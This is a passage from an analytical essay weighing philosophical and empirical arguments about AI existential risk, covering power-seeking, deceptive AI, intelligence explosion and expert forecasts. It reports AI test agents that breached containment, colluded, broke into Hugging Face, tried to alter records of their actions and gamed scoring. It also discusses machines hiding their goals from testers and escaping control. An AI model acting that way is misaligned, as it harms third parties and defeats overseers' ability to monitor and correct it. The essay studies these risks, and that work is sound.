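Thorstad's example of computer chips falls well short of that. Transistor numbers doubled between 21 and 22 times from 1971 to 2014, so an eighteenfold fall in productivity means that each doubling needed only about 14 per cent more research than the one before. If research effort had also doubled each time, chips would have improved explosively. But doubling transistor numbers need not double a system's ability to do research, which makes his point about slow gains in ability more important. Progress would slow down if it took more than about five doublings of transistor numbers to double that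 ability. If it took ten, for example, each doubling of ability would need nearly four times as much research as the last.

Bottlenecks limit how much research a more capable system can do. Suppose slow experiments and a shortage of chips mean that a system twice as capable gets only 41 per cent more research done. With r at 2, every doubling of capability would take 12 months, and a thousandfold gain would take ten years instead of a little over three. That is much slower than in Bostrom's model, but governments would still struggle to keep up.

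Physical limits matter only if AI reaches them before it becomes dangerous. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of whether AI could make the world economy grow explosively, accepts that resources must eventually limit output but estimates that the economy could grow at least a hundredfold first. That estimate is for output, not intelligence, so it doesn't refute Thorstad, but it shows that a limit can exist and still be far off.

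The defenders' evidence is also thin. Chalmers argued that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He compared Alan Turing, who could design a computer, with an average person, who could design nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also objects that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Bostrom gave more detail, suggesting for instance that a system could improve quickly by reading the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad accepts that such improvements are plausible, but sees no reason to think they would continue for long enough.

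Thorstad is right that nobody has shown that AI would, within months, leave people as far behind as mice are behind us. But *Rebooting the singularity*, a reply to recent philosophical critics, describes the hypothesis more modestly, as a period of rapid technological progress once AI can contribute to AI research. Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. The objections therefore weaken predictions of a sudden takeover much more than they weaken the threat claim.

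### Whether "intelligence" has two meanings

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object to how the argument combines great ability with arbitrary goals. In *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, a forum post about their paper, one of them states the two premises they consider essential. The first is that superintelligence is possible and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis.

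Müller and Cannon think that the two premises use "intelligence" in different senses. In the orthogonality thesis, it means instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding the means to a given end, and they accept that the thesis may be true in that sense. But they argue that a machine could threaten humanity only if it had general intelligence, which includes the ability to think about its own goals and change them. Such a machine would want its goals to make rational and ethical sense, so it might not keep an absurd one. If they are right, a machine that would keep making paperclips at any cost could not defeat humanity.

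Bales and colleagues reply that people have threatened large parts of humanity without first examining and reforming their goals, even though they had general intelligence in every sense that Müller and Cannon require. They also say that the argument for catastrophe needs only systems that are very good at tasks that help with gaining power, such as spreading misinformation or developing weapons, rather than a single quality called general intelligence. Skill at finding means to an end may be enough for those tasks.

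Thinking about a goal also doesn't guarantee replacing it with a better one. A man who wonders whether he should keep working so hard usually judges his ambition by other things he cares about, such as his health or his children. A machine that cared only about paperclips would have nothing else to judge paperclips by. Müller and Cannon could answer that reason supplies a standard, but they would then have to settle the dispute between Kant and Hume.

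These replies address the charge that the argument uses one term in two senses. They leave open a more practical doubt, which Bales and colleagues credit to Ben Goertzel. On this view, the goals of real systems won't be arbitrary because they will come from human intentions, training materials and technical limits, so the orthogonality thesis could be true without mattering.

### Useful power and catastrophic power

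In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad separates three claims that people often treat as one:

- **Goal Realization:** some things, such as power, would help agents with many different goals to achieve them.
- **Goal Pursuit:** many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** many would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would lose its power permanently and catastrophically.

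The argument for catastrophe needs the last claim, but most of the familiar examples support only the first. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow says that becoming a billionaire would be useful to him, but that he values the money less than the time it would take to get. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne apply the point to countries, which seek power without destroying every rival, perhaps because they care at least a little about their rivals' people.

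People who fear catastrophe can reply that all these agents care about someone, whereas Russell's coffee robot cares only about coffee. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says the danger is "not malice, but indifference". A little concern might not be enough either, since people care somewhat about orangutans and still harm them. Some add that gaining power would have such small drawbacks for a superintelligence that it would need only a weak reason to try. Gallow answers that a drawback is simply something an agent doesn't want, so nobody can say the drawbacks would be small without already knowing what the machine wants.

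It is also unclear what it means for power to help with a goal. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that the case for convergence needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. One natural account is that something promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but that depends on what alternative it is compared with. Controlling the world's coffee supply would give the robot a better chance of fetching a cup than having no coffee at all, but it might not give the robot a better chance than walking to the kitchen.

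#### What the theorems prove

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that capable agents would seek power. The best-known result comes from a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They define power roughly as an agent's ability to achieve whatever goals it might have. They show that, for most ways of assigning rewards to the states an agent could end up in, the agent does better by keeping more options open.

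In a simplified case, an agent can either shut down for good or settle in any one of ten other states. If we assign eleven different rewards to these eleven states in every possible order, shutdown gets the highest reward in only one in eleven of the assignments, so most of these agents would avoid it.

Thorstad objects that this doesn't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Taking everyone else's resources goes further than avoiding shutdown, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would do it. An agent with more power in their sense is better placed to get what it wants, which might be to help people or save whales.

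He also shows how easily the count can change. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a set of linked states that the agent can never leave, where it does something harmless such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 100 states and ten others remain, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in 100 cases out of 110, so most agents would go there. If that prediction is good, the danger has an easy remedy. But it is more plausible that the prediction is bad, because any sensible agent would regard all that sheep-counting as much the same thing, in which case counting states doesn't predict behaviour in the original case either.

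Perhaps no real agent could easily have had the rearranged rewards. Thorstad imagines meeting an old lady trying to cross the street. He could help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, so most ways of shuffling his values would make him a criminal. But adding more crimes to the list wouldn't make him more likely to commit one, because his values came from his upbringing and not from a shuffle. This is a strong objection to using the theorem as a forecast, but it doesn't show that training gives a machine anything as reliable as an upbringing.

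#### An agent with random desires

Gallow grants the pessimists more than Thorstad does. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia with desires picked at random from all possible desires, and uses decision theory to work out what she would probably do. She is equally likely to prefer either of any two options. In a one-off decision with three options, she has at least a 25 per cent chance of choosing each, so she can't have more than a 50 per cent chance of choosing any one of them.

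He does find that Sia leans towards actions that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards choices that give her more choices later. Suppose she can see five prizes in turn and has to take one, which ends the game. The first prize has a 20 per cent chance of being her favourite, so there is an 80 per cent chance that she will wait.

These tendencies don't lead directly to disaster. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. Her liking for later choices makes her more likely to play, so it isn't a desire to stay alive. Killing everyone might also leave her with fewer decisions to make, since other people's actions create many of them. An action can also be more likely than its alternatives without being likely. A person asked for a number between one and a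 billion is more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably choose neither.

A critic can answer that Gallow should compare kinds of plan as well as single plans. Suppose Sia has 1,000 possible plans, each equally likely to be her favourite, and 900 of them begin with gathering resources. She then has a 90 per cent chance of beginning that way, though no single plan is likely. When a reader argued that most random desires would favour gaining control early and using it later, Gallow replied that he wasn't at all confident about what would happen in that case. His paper therefore leaves convergence on resources possible, but shows that anyone who predicts it has to argue for it by describing the decisions a real machine would face.

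Bales and colleagues raise an objection that applies to both Gallow and the pessimists. Developers don't choose a system's desires at random, so we may learn little about the systems they build from a result about random desires.

#### Whether a machine would keep its goals

Southan, Ward and Semler question even the tendency that Gallow found most plausible. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, they argue that instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has, but not to keep those goals. Suppose a machine that wants to make paperclips decides to stop wanting them. It never fails to pursue a goal that it has, because it still has the goal until the change and has no reason to make paperclips afterwards.

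The obvious reply is that the machine would foresee the problem. If it chooses actions by predicting how many paperclips will result, it will predict that giving up the goal leads to fewer paperclips, so it will choose something else. This follows from how the machine works, so it doesn't need to obey a rule of rationality. The machine might also keep its goal if it believed that acting against that goal later would be morally wrong. But in an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, one of the three points out that the case for convergence isn't supposed to depend on such moral beliefs.

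The argument may be right about what rationality requires, and it matters for systems that consider only their next step. But it offers little reassurance about a system that makes long-term plans, because the system's makers need to know what it will do, and it can do things that rationality doesn't require.

Another objection bears on several of the premises. According to Bales and colleagues, Peter Salib argues that an AI system might not want to improve itself, because it might be unable to control the goals of its improved successor. If people can't reliably give a machine the goals they want, a machine may have the same trouble with its successor. A system determined to protect its goals would therefore have a reason to prevent an intelligence explosion. This is a problem for anyone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible but also expects machines to redesign themselves eagerly. Still,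 it may not slow progress much, since companies could keep building better systems even if the existing ones didn't want them to.

The general argument for instrumental convergence is weaker than people often suppose. It shows that power would be useful to many agents, and gives some reason to expect a capable planner to protect its goals and options. But whether a machine would harm humanity to gain power depends on how much it cares about people, which depends on its training.

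### What training puts into a machine

Thorstad accepts that training will give machines some wrong goals, but doubts that the goals will be wrong enough to threaten humanity. A machine that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned without endangering anyone. A dangerous machine would have to give far too little weight to people losing control, or so much weight to something else that it outweighed everything.

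The usual examples of failed training are much less serious than that. Researchers rewarded one agent for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but it also came to value the keys themselves, and when there were plenty it collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad says many of these failures involve very simple systems, and broad training makes such mistakes rarer. He tried one of Russell's examples on OpenAI's GPT-4o, asking whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer as quickly as possible. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

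This is good evidence that language models understand what people mean. Russell's picture of a machine that follows an instruction literally because it doesn't understand what was meant now looks dated. But a machine can understand morality without caring about it, just as Carlsmith's chess system could learn what "ought" means and still try to lose. A model with terrible goals might give the same answer that Thorstad received. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face could probably have explained why hacking is wrong. The premise now depends on the possibility that training produces a machine that knows what people want and only behaves as if it wanted the same.

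#### When good behaviour stops being evidence

In 2015 the philosopher John Danaher compared this suspicion with sceptical theism, a reply to the problem of evil. When someone points to suffering that seems to serve no purpose, a sceptical theist answers that God may have reasons for it beyond human understanding. Critics object that if God's reasons are beyond us, believers can't be sure that God has no good reason to deceive them about everything else.

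Danaher thinks that people who fear a deceptive AI face a similar difficulty. If a machine that behaves well for years may only be waiting for a chance to do harm, its good behaviour is no evidence that it is safe. It is then hard to say what would be evidence, or why people shouldn't be just as suspicious of systems they already trust.

The comparison is fair to anyone who says that no test could ever reveal a deceptive machine. But researchers can examine a model's internal workings, copy it, and put each copy in a different situation, none of which they can do with God. The suspicion also doesn't apply equally to every system, because a system can deceive its testers on purpose only if it knows they are testing it, has a reason to mislead them, and can keep up the deception.

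How much a successful test proves depends on how often a deceptive system would fail it. Suppose a model is equally likely to be honest or deceptive, and an honest one always passes. If a deceptive one fails each test 10 per cent of the time, then after 20 independent tests without a failure, the chance that the model is deceptive falls from 50 to about 11 per cent. If a deceptive one fails only 1 per cent of the time, the chance falls only to 45 per cent. If it never fails, testing is useless, and Danaher's comparison is exact. The comparison could become more accurate as AI improves, because more capable systems may make fewer slips. This gives researchers a reason to look inside the models, but Thorstad himself notes that even current systems are hard to interpret.

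### Whether a machine could defeat humanity

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, doubt that a machine could defeat humanity. They say that when one species has driven another extinct, it has done so by competing for resources, hunting, or altering the climate or habitat. AI does none of these on its own at present. Because it depends on people for electricity, metals, chips and cables, Richards and colleagues expect a superintelligence to protect humanity for much the same reason that people should protect the plants that produce their oxygen.

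In their view, people would become dispensable only if machines could run the whole supply chain, from mining to chip-making. Robotics is developing much more slowly than software, so reaching that point would take a long time, and each major step would give people a chance to intervene. Swoboda and colleagues call this reasoning "Checkpoints for Intervention" and examine it as one of three popular arguments.

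Dependence on people makes a sudden attack less likely, because a machine that killed everyone today would soon lose its power supply. But the machine could wait until it no longer needed people, or force them to work for it. A checkpoint helps only if people recognise it and are willing to stop, and companies will have strong commercial reasons to automate each stage. Bales and colleagues add that people might hand power over to AI because it is useful, for instance by letting it control military drones.

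Richards and colleagues also argue that intelligence doesn't decide which species survive. Their example is the Late Devonian period, when the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and may have helped to wipe out three-quarters of all species, many of them more intelligent than plants. This is a good objection to the idea that the more intelligent species always wins. But it is hardly reassuring, because it suggests that organisms can help cause a mass extinction without planning to.

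The premise is stronger for a distant future than for the next few years, because AI still depends on people to keep it running. That dependence is the best reason for thinking that people would win a conflict with AI, and it would disappear if they automated mines, factories and power stations.

### Whether an aligned machine would be safe

In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (August 2026), the philosopher David Klotz suggests that general intelligence may endanger any species that has it. His argument doesn't depend on machines having bad goals. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years and has acquired several ways of destroying itself, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics, mostly within the last century. Horseshoe crabs have existed about 1,500 times as long without creating any threat to their own survival.

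Klotz thinks this is no accident, because anything able to understand and change the world at a deep level can also upset it in ways nobody can predict or control. The physics that explained the atom also made the atomic bomb possible. He therefore expects even a well-aligned AGI to create existential risks, perhaps much faster than people have.

He supports this with evidence from biology. The animals that survived the asteroid impact 66 million years ago tended to be small, to eat many kinds of food, and to live in burrows or water. Researchers who study which species survived don't list intelligence among the advantages. Another study found that mammals with larger brains face a greater risk of extinction, because they have longer pregnancies and fewer young.

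The comparison with horseshoe crabs is unfair in two ways. Horseshoe crabs are a group of related species, while *Homo sapiens* is only one. They are also famous because they survived, and a list of ancient survivors leaves out the unintelligent species that died out. The asteroid alone eliminated about 76 per cent of species, none of which had human-level intelligence. Klotz concedes that no species clever enough to deflect an asteroid has ever faced one, and that 300,000 years is too short to judge whether general intelligence helps a species survive.

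The biology therefore doesn't show that intelligence shortens the life of a species. The point about dangerous knowledge is stronger, and it doesn't depend on the horseshoe crab example. An obedient machine could help one person design a virus and another design a vaccine, and whether people would be safer depends on which is easier to make and use. Solving alignment would remove one route to catastrophe but leave others open. Klotz doesn't ask for a ban on AGI, but he thinks its developers should have to show that the risks are manageable, rather than critics having to prove that they aren't.

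### What would settle each dispute

Researchers could settle much of the argument about an intelligence explosion by measuring how much extra research each doubling of AI's research ability requires. If that amount more than doubles each time, progress will slow even when AI does all the work. They would also have to measure how much more research a better system can do without more chips, since a shortage of chips could hold back progress even if each doubling requires relatively little extra research.

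Researchers could test Müller and Cannon's view by training systems of increasing ability to pursue a pointless goal, then giving them time to think about it and the freedom to drop it. If the more capable systems consistently gave it up, that would suggest that intelligence leads to better goals. Researchers would have to leave out the training that teaches models to sound decent, because otherwise the result would only reflect that training.

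Instrumental convergence needs to be tested on realistic systems, because no theorem about all possible goals will be enough. Researchers could give these systems ordinary tasks and chances to gain control at other people's expense, then gradually increase both the benefit and the harm. Thorstad's view predicts that the systems will stop well before the harm becomes severe. If they carried on whenever the benefit was large enough, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit would be much more plausible. The timing problem needs a philosophical argument about whether being disposed to keep a goal is part of having one.

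Danaher's challenge can be tested. One team could train some models to have a hidden goal and others to have none, and a second team could try to tell them apart. If the second team kept succeeding as the models became more capable, its failure to find a hidden goal in a model would be real evidence that the model was safe. If the team regularly misidentified the models, good behaviour would prove very little.

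The dispute about whether machines could defeat humanity depends largely on how long the machines could run without human help. Engineers could estimate this time for a data centre, a power grid or a chip factory, and track whether it grows from days to years. Klotz's claim is the hardest to test, because we know of only one species with general intelligence. He would need to show why the power to cause disasters must grow faster than the power to prevent them, and his critics would need to show why it doesn't have to.

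## What AI systems and forecasts show about the likelihood

By October 2026, people could check parts of the argument for catastrophe against real AI systems. Measurements of what AI can do, and of how much it contributes to AI research, are evidence about whether people can build AGI and whether it would lead to far more capable systems. How AI agents behave is evidence about whether training gives them the goals their makers intend and whether they seek power. In surveys, experts judge the whole argument at once, so it is hard to tell which premise an expert doubts.

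### How long a task AI can finish

A model's "time horizon" is how long human experts take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures it mostly on software tasks. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that time horizons doubled about every 7 months at first, and have doubled about every 3 months since 2024. In 2023 the best systems could manage only tasks of a few seconds, but they now complete AI research tasks that take experts hours or days.

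Chan and colleagues expect that, if the recent trend continues, AI will complete tasks by mid-2028 that would take an expert several months. They call such extrapolations tentative, and the result depends heavily on the doubling rate. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that it tested in March 2026, at 16 hours or more. Starting from 16 hours, the horizon would grow in 27 months to about six working weeks if it doubled every 7 months, or to about four working years if it doubled every 3 months. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its present set of tasks, so it can't yet tell which rate newer models are following.

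A model with a time horizon of 16 hours still fails half the tasks of that length. That success rate may be good enough when a person can check the result quickly, but not when a mistake would go unnoticed. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced people can solve, and that success on a benchmark doesn't always make real work faster. An automated system has written a research paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop, where standards can be lower than at the main conference.

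These results make it much harder to believe that people can't build AGI. They don't show that AGI is close. Most of the tasks involve software, where a computer can often check the answer, but AGI would have to handle nearly all intellectual work.

### How much AI research AI does

Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80 per cent of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. The company also estimates that AI completed 26 per cent of its research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, compared with 1 per cent in March. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so outsiders have reason to want an independent check.

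If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The actual gain could be larger, because AI also helps people with the other 74 per cent, or smaller, because people have to check what it produces. Engineers at Anthropic merged roughly eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But the company has reported no sustained doubling of its research pace, so writing code was evidently not what held most of the research back.

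Experts disagree about what such figures mean. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on the subject in July 2025. It reported that some observers saw AI's growing role in research as a sign that full automation was coming, while others saw it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

### Whether the feedback loop has started

In a September 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues argue that AI research may become fully automated within a few years and that this could cause an intelligence explosion through better software alone. Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Hilary Greaves, who analysed the concept of existential catastrophe.

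Chan and colleagues use a company's computing power to estimate how many researchers it could replace with AI. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) per day. In one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on work of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, and Chan and colleagues give a range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would cost no more to run than today's models, and that OpenAI would use all its capacity for running models on this work, leaving none for customers.

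A workforce that large would not cause an explosion if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough. In the earlier model, progress accelerates only if the returns to research, r, are above 1. Chan and colleagues cite estimates from three areas of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Using an average of these, they calculate that each doubling of software quality would take about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, nine doublings would take about 17 months, and AI would then be improving ten times as fast as today.

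The evidence for those values of r is weak. In two of the three areas, the range of plausible values extends well below 1, where progress would slow down. The estimates also come from years when companies were rapidly buying more computing power, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from the extra chips. Chan and colleagues say this would make the estimates of r too high, but they also give reasons the estimates might be too low, such as leaving out improvements made after a model's initial training.

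They are less sure about other obstacles. If experiments need proportionally more computing power as AI models grow, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not produce an explosion. Training a leading model can take three months or more, which limits how often a better system can help build its successor. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Ord centres his mathematics on this delay. He concludes that the most extreme kind of growth, in which capability heads towards infinity by a fixed date, is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. But he also describes less extreme growth that is still faster than exponential, so his result does not rule out very rapid change.

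In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to measure whether the feedback loop is already strong enough to keep AI progress accelerating without more people or chips. They estimate that this would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rates AI models on a common scale of ability, to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Since the launch of coding agents, the gain per point has been about 9 per cent. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, although the loops seem to be getting stronger.

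A simple calculation gives roughly the same threshold. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates implying that a 2.7-fold improvement in the efficiency of AI algorithms adds about 6.5 points of capability. Suppose that multiplying research effort by some factor eventually multiplies efficiency by the same factor. The loop then keeps accelerating only if those 6.5 points make research more than 2.7 times as productive, or roughly 15 per cent more productive per point. At 9 per cent per point, the loop is about 60 per cent as strong as it must be to keep accelerating. An advance of 10 points would eventually lead to 6 more, those would lead to 3.6, and the total would level off at about 25.

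This is a back-of-the-envelope calculation, as Cunningham and colleagues say, and the 9 per cent comes from engineers' own reports. People are poor judges of their own productivity. In one METR survey, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while the figure for Claude Mythos Preview at Anthropic was about 4.

The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because Chan and colleagues calculate what would happen if AI did all the research, while Cunningham and colleagues measure a loop in which people still do much of it. Chan and colleagues cite the other paper and agree that AI has not reached the threshold, but they think newer systems are probably approaching it. The evidence therefore moderately supports the premise that AGI would lead to much more capable systems, and gives weaker support to the idea that this would happen within months.

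### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents on cybersecurity tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Chan and colleagues summarise what happened, using reports by OpenAI and by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The agents communicated through a makeshift message board and accessed the internet without permission. They broke into Hugging Face to obtain private information and tried to alter the records of their actions. METR found that about 700 of them joined the attack, which seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored.

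Anthropic disclosed a similar case the same month, in which its models broke into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests.

People who fear a loss of control see the Hugging Face attack as evidence that training can produce goals nobody intended. OpenAI wanted its agents to complete the tasks within certain limits, but they treated the limits as obstacles and gathered whatever access would help them. Russell's coffee robot would do much the same. Chan and colleagues use the case to illustrate how a misaligned system might escape containment, and worry that more capable systems could keep running outside their developers' computers.

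Two writers in Breakthrough Journal, who have spent much of their careers disputing predictions of environmental catastrophe, blame poor engineering and security instead. The agents learned to cheat, they say, because training rewarded cheating that went undetected. They say OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks, almost unlimited computing power and a badly secured test environment, and deliberately switched off safeguards it uses in its commercial products. The writers see little evidence that the agents acted of their own will.

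That account is convincing, but it supports one of the premises more than it acknowledges, namely that present methods do not reliably give a system the goals its makers intend. A system that learns to cheat because its training rewarded cheating is an example, whether or not it has volition. The real disagreement is about the remedy. If ordinary safeguards would have stopped the agents, the incident shows that OpenAI was careless. But if safeguards work less well as systems become more capable, the same carelessness will be far more dangerous in a few years.

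The Breakthrough Journal article adds that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards. It compares the incidents to test flights, which push an aircraft to its limits so that engineers can find its faults. This is a fair defence of testing, but a test flight that damages someone else's property has gone wrong. Companies also use their most capable systems internally before they sell them, so the safety of commercial products may be weak evidence about the systems most likely to cause trouble.

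The incident does not show an attempt to disempower humanity on either reading. The agents sought information that would help them with a test, not lasting control over people, and as far as anyone knows they did not seek money, weapons or influence. The incident supports Thorstad's claim of Goal Pursuit, that intelligent agents will often pursue things that are useful to them, but provides little evidence for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which would require agents to continue even when the harm to people became enormous.

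How much the incident should change someone's mind depends on what else could have caused it. Suppose she had thought there was a 10 per cent chance that ordinary training produces systems willing to take power from people. If she thinks such an attack is three times as likely when training does produce such systems as when it doesn't, she should raise her estimate to 25 per cent. If she thinks rewarded cheating and poor security would have led to the same attack either way, her estimate should stay at 10 per cent.

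Two details are worrying whichever reading is correct. Hundreds of agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart managed to cooperate, which matters because some developers hope to use AI systems to supervise other AI systems. The agents also tried to hide what they had done. Investigators found out, which suggests that current systems still make the kind of mistake testers rely on. But Chan and colleagues, citing OpenAI's report on GPT-6, say that recent generations of AI have become harder to oversee.

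### What researchers and forecasters say

The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group. In its late 2023 survey, 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal replied, about 15 per cent of those the group contacted. Their median estimate was a 5 per cent chance that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The low response rate makes it hard to know whether worried researchers were more or less willing to take part than others.

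AI Impacts asked a different, randomly chosen group for the chance that human inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, and their median answer was 10 per cent. Loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause that outcome, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Describing how something might happen makes it easier to imagine, and that can double people's estimates when they have little else to go on, so the respondents probably weren't careless.

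In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events over months or a few years, and experts on various existential risks. Participants shared their reasoning and could revise their answers. The experts' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was about 3 per cent, and the superforecasters' was about 0.4 per cent.

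The superforecasters' good record is a better reason to trust them on elections and wars, which have many past parallels, than on events unlike anything that has happened before. The experts know more about AI, but people who think a danger is serious are more likely to make a career of studying it. In a later project, worried and sceptical forecasters spent months in discussion, but their views barely converged.

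Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and people to make it safe. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", and that he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team to reduce the risk. His change of view deserves more weight than a warning from someone who has always expected disaster, but "meaningful" could mean a 2 per cent chance or a 30 per cent chance.

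### How 272 experts ranked the risks

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts to compare loss of control with other dangers. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and revise their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed every round. The experts assessed 24 kinds of risk over the next five years, but judged severity and probability only for subjects they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each risk.

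Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and organisations would take no new measures against AI's risks, then assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective ones. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity, followed by misalignment.

| Risk | Average severity out of 5, no new measures | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | Chance of catastrophe, practical measures |
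|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |
| Misalignment | 3.44 or less | about 17% | 9% |

Misalignment is outside the top five, though the experts thought it more likely than false information to cause a catastrophe. They ranked it lower only because they expected less harm from it on average. Some of their concern about losing control probably went into the category of dangerous capabilities, which covers harm from misaligned machines as well as from people who misuse them.

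These percentages are higher than the tournament's 3 per cent, but they measure something much milder. A catastrophe in this study could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or severe damage to institutions such as democracy. Hurricane Katrina would qualify on cost alone. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000, whereas a catastrophe in the tournament meant about 800 million deaths, or one person in ten. Saeri and colleagues report that forecasts of a catastrophe on that larger scale by 2030 range from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent.

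The study also has weaknesses that probably raise its figures. Some of the experts nominated themselves, and people who worry about AI are more likely to do that. Experts assessed only their own subjects, and they may worry about those more than other people do. Saeri and colleagues warn that domain experts often give higher probabilities to extreme events than superforecasters do.

Adding the probabilities would also be a mistake, because one event could count under several headings. An AI that helped someone make a biological weapon might count both as a dangerous capability and as a weapon. The ranking is more useful than the percentages. It suggests that specialists consider loss of control a real possibility, but that over five years many worry at least as much about what people will do with AI.

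### What "p(doom)" leaves out

People often reduce all of this to one number, "p(doom)", the probability that AI will lead to disaster. The term has no fixed definition of what counts as doom, when it has to happen, or what people do in the meantime. Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent is for everyone dying within ten years. Carlsmith's original 5 per cent covers nearly fifty years and includes outcomes in which people survive without power. MIRI's 90 per cent is conditional on governments failing to act, so someone could accept both it and Hubinger's figure if she thought governments would probably act. Hubinger's and Carlsmith's figures are harder to reconcile. Carlsmith's covers a longer period and more outcomes, so it ought to be higher than Hubinger's. But Carlsmith counted only the danger from machines that seek power, so his figure could be lower if much of the danger comes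 from other sources.

Readers could more easily tell whether two figures conflict if each forecasting question named the outcome, the date and the assumed response. For example, researchers could ask for the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2040 if governments pass no new laws.

Even a precise question would be hard to answer well. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she considers 10 per cent likely happen about 10 per cent of the time. A weather forecaster can check this every week, but nobody can check it for human extinction, which can happen at most once and would leave no one to score the forecasts. If AI has not caused human extinction by 2100, people will still not know whether the right figure in 2026 was 0.1 per cent or 20 per cent.

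The Breakthrough Journal article argues that extinction is the wrong standard. It cites a 2025 RAND study that ruled out extinction by nuclear war because the world has too few warheads to kill everyone, though enough to kill hundreds of millions and perhaps billions. This is a strong reason for governments not to wait for proof that everyone could die. It doesn't make extinction less likely, and anyone who gives special weight to future generations will still want to know whether a catastrophe would leave survivors.

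In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) help explain why the estimates are so far apart. They used language models to break the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into separate premises, then compared optimists with pessimists. On existential risk, the two sides disagreed mainly about what will happen and what causes what, and rarely about current facts. For example, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today, but they disagree about how quickly it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

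Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and what people argue in public may not be what persuaded them. But if the finding holds more widely, another impressive test result may change few minds, because both sides already accept such results. Evidence about how capability changes over time and what happens after a failure should matter more.

### What should change an estimate

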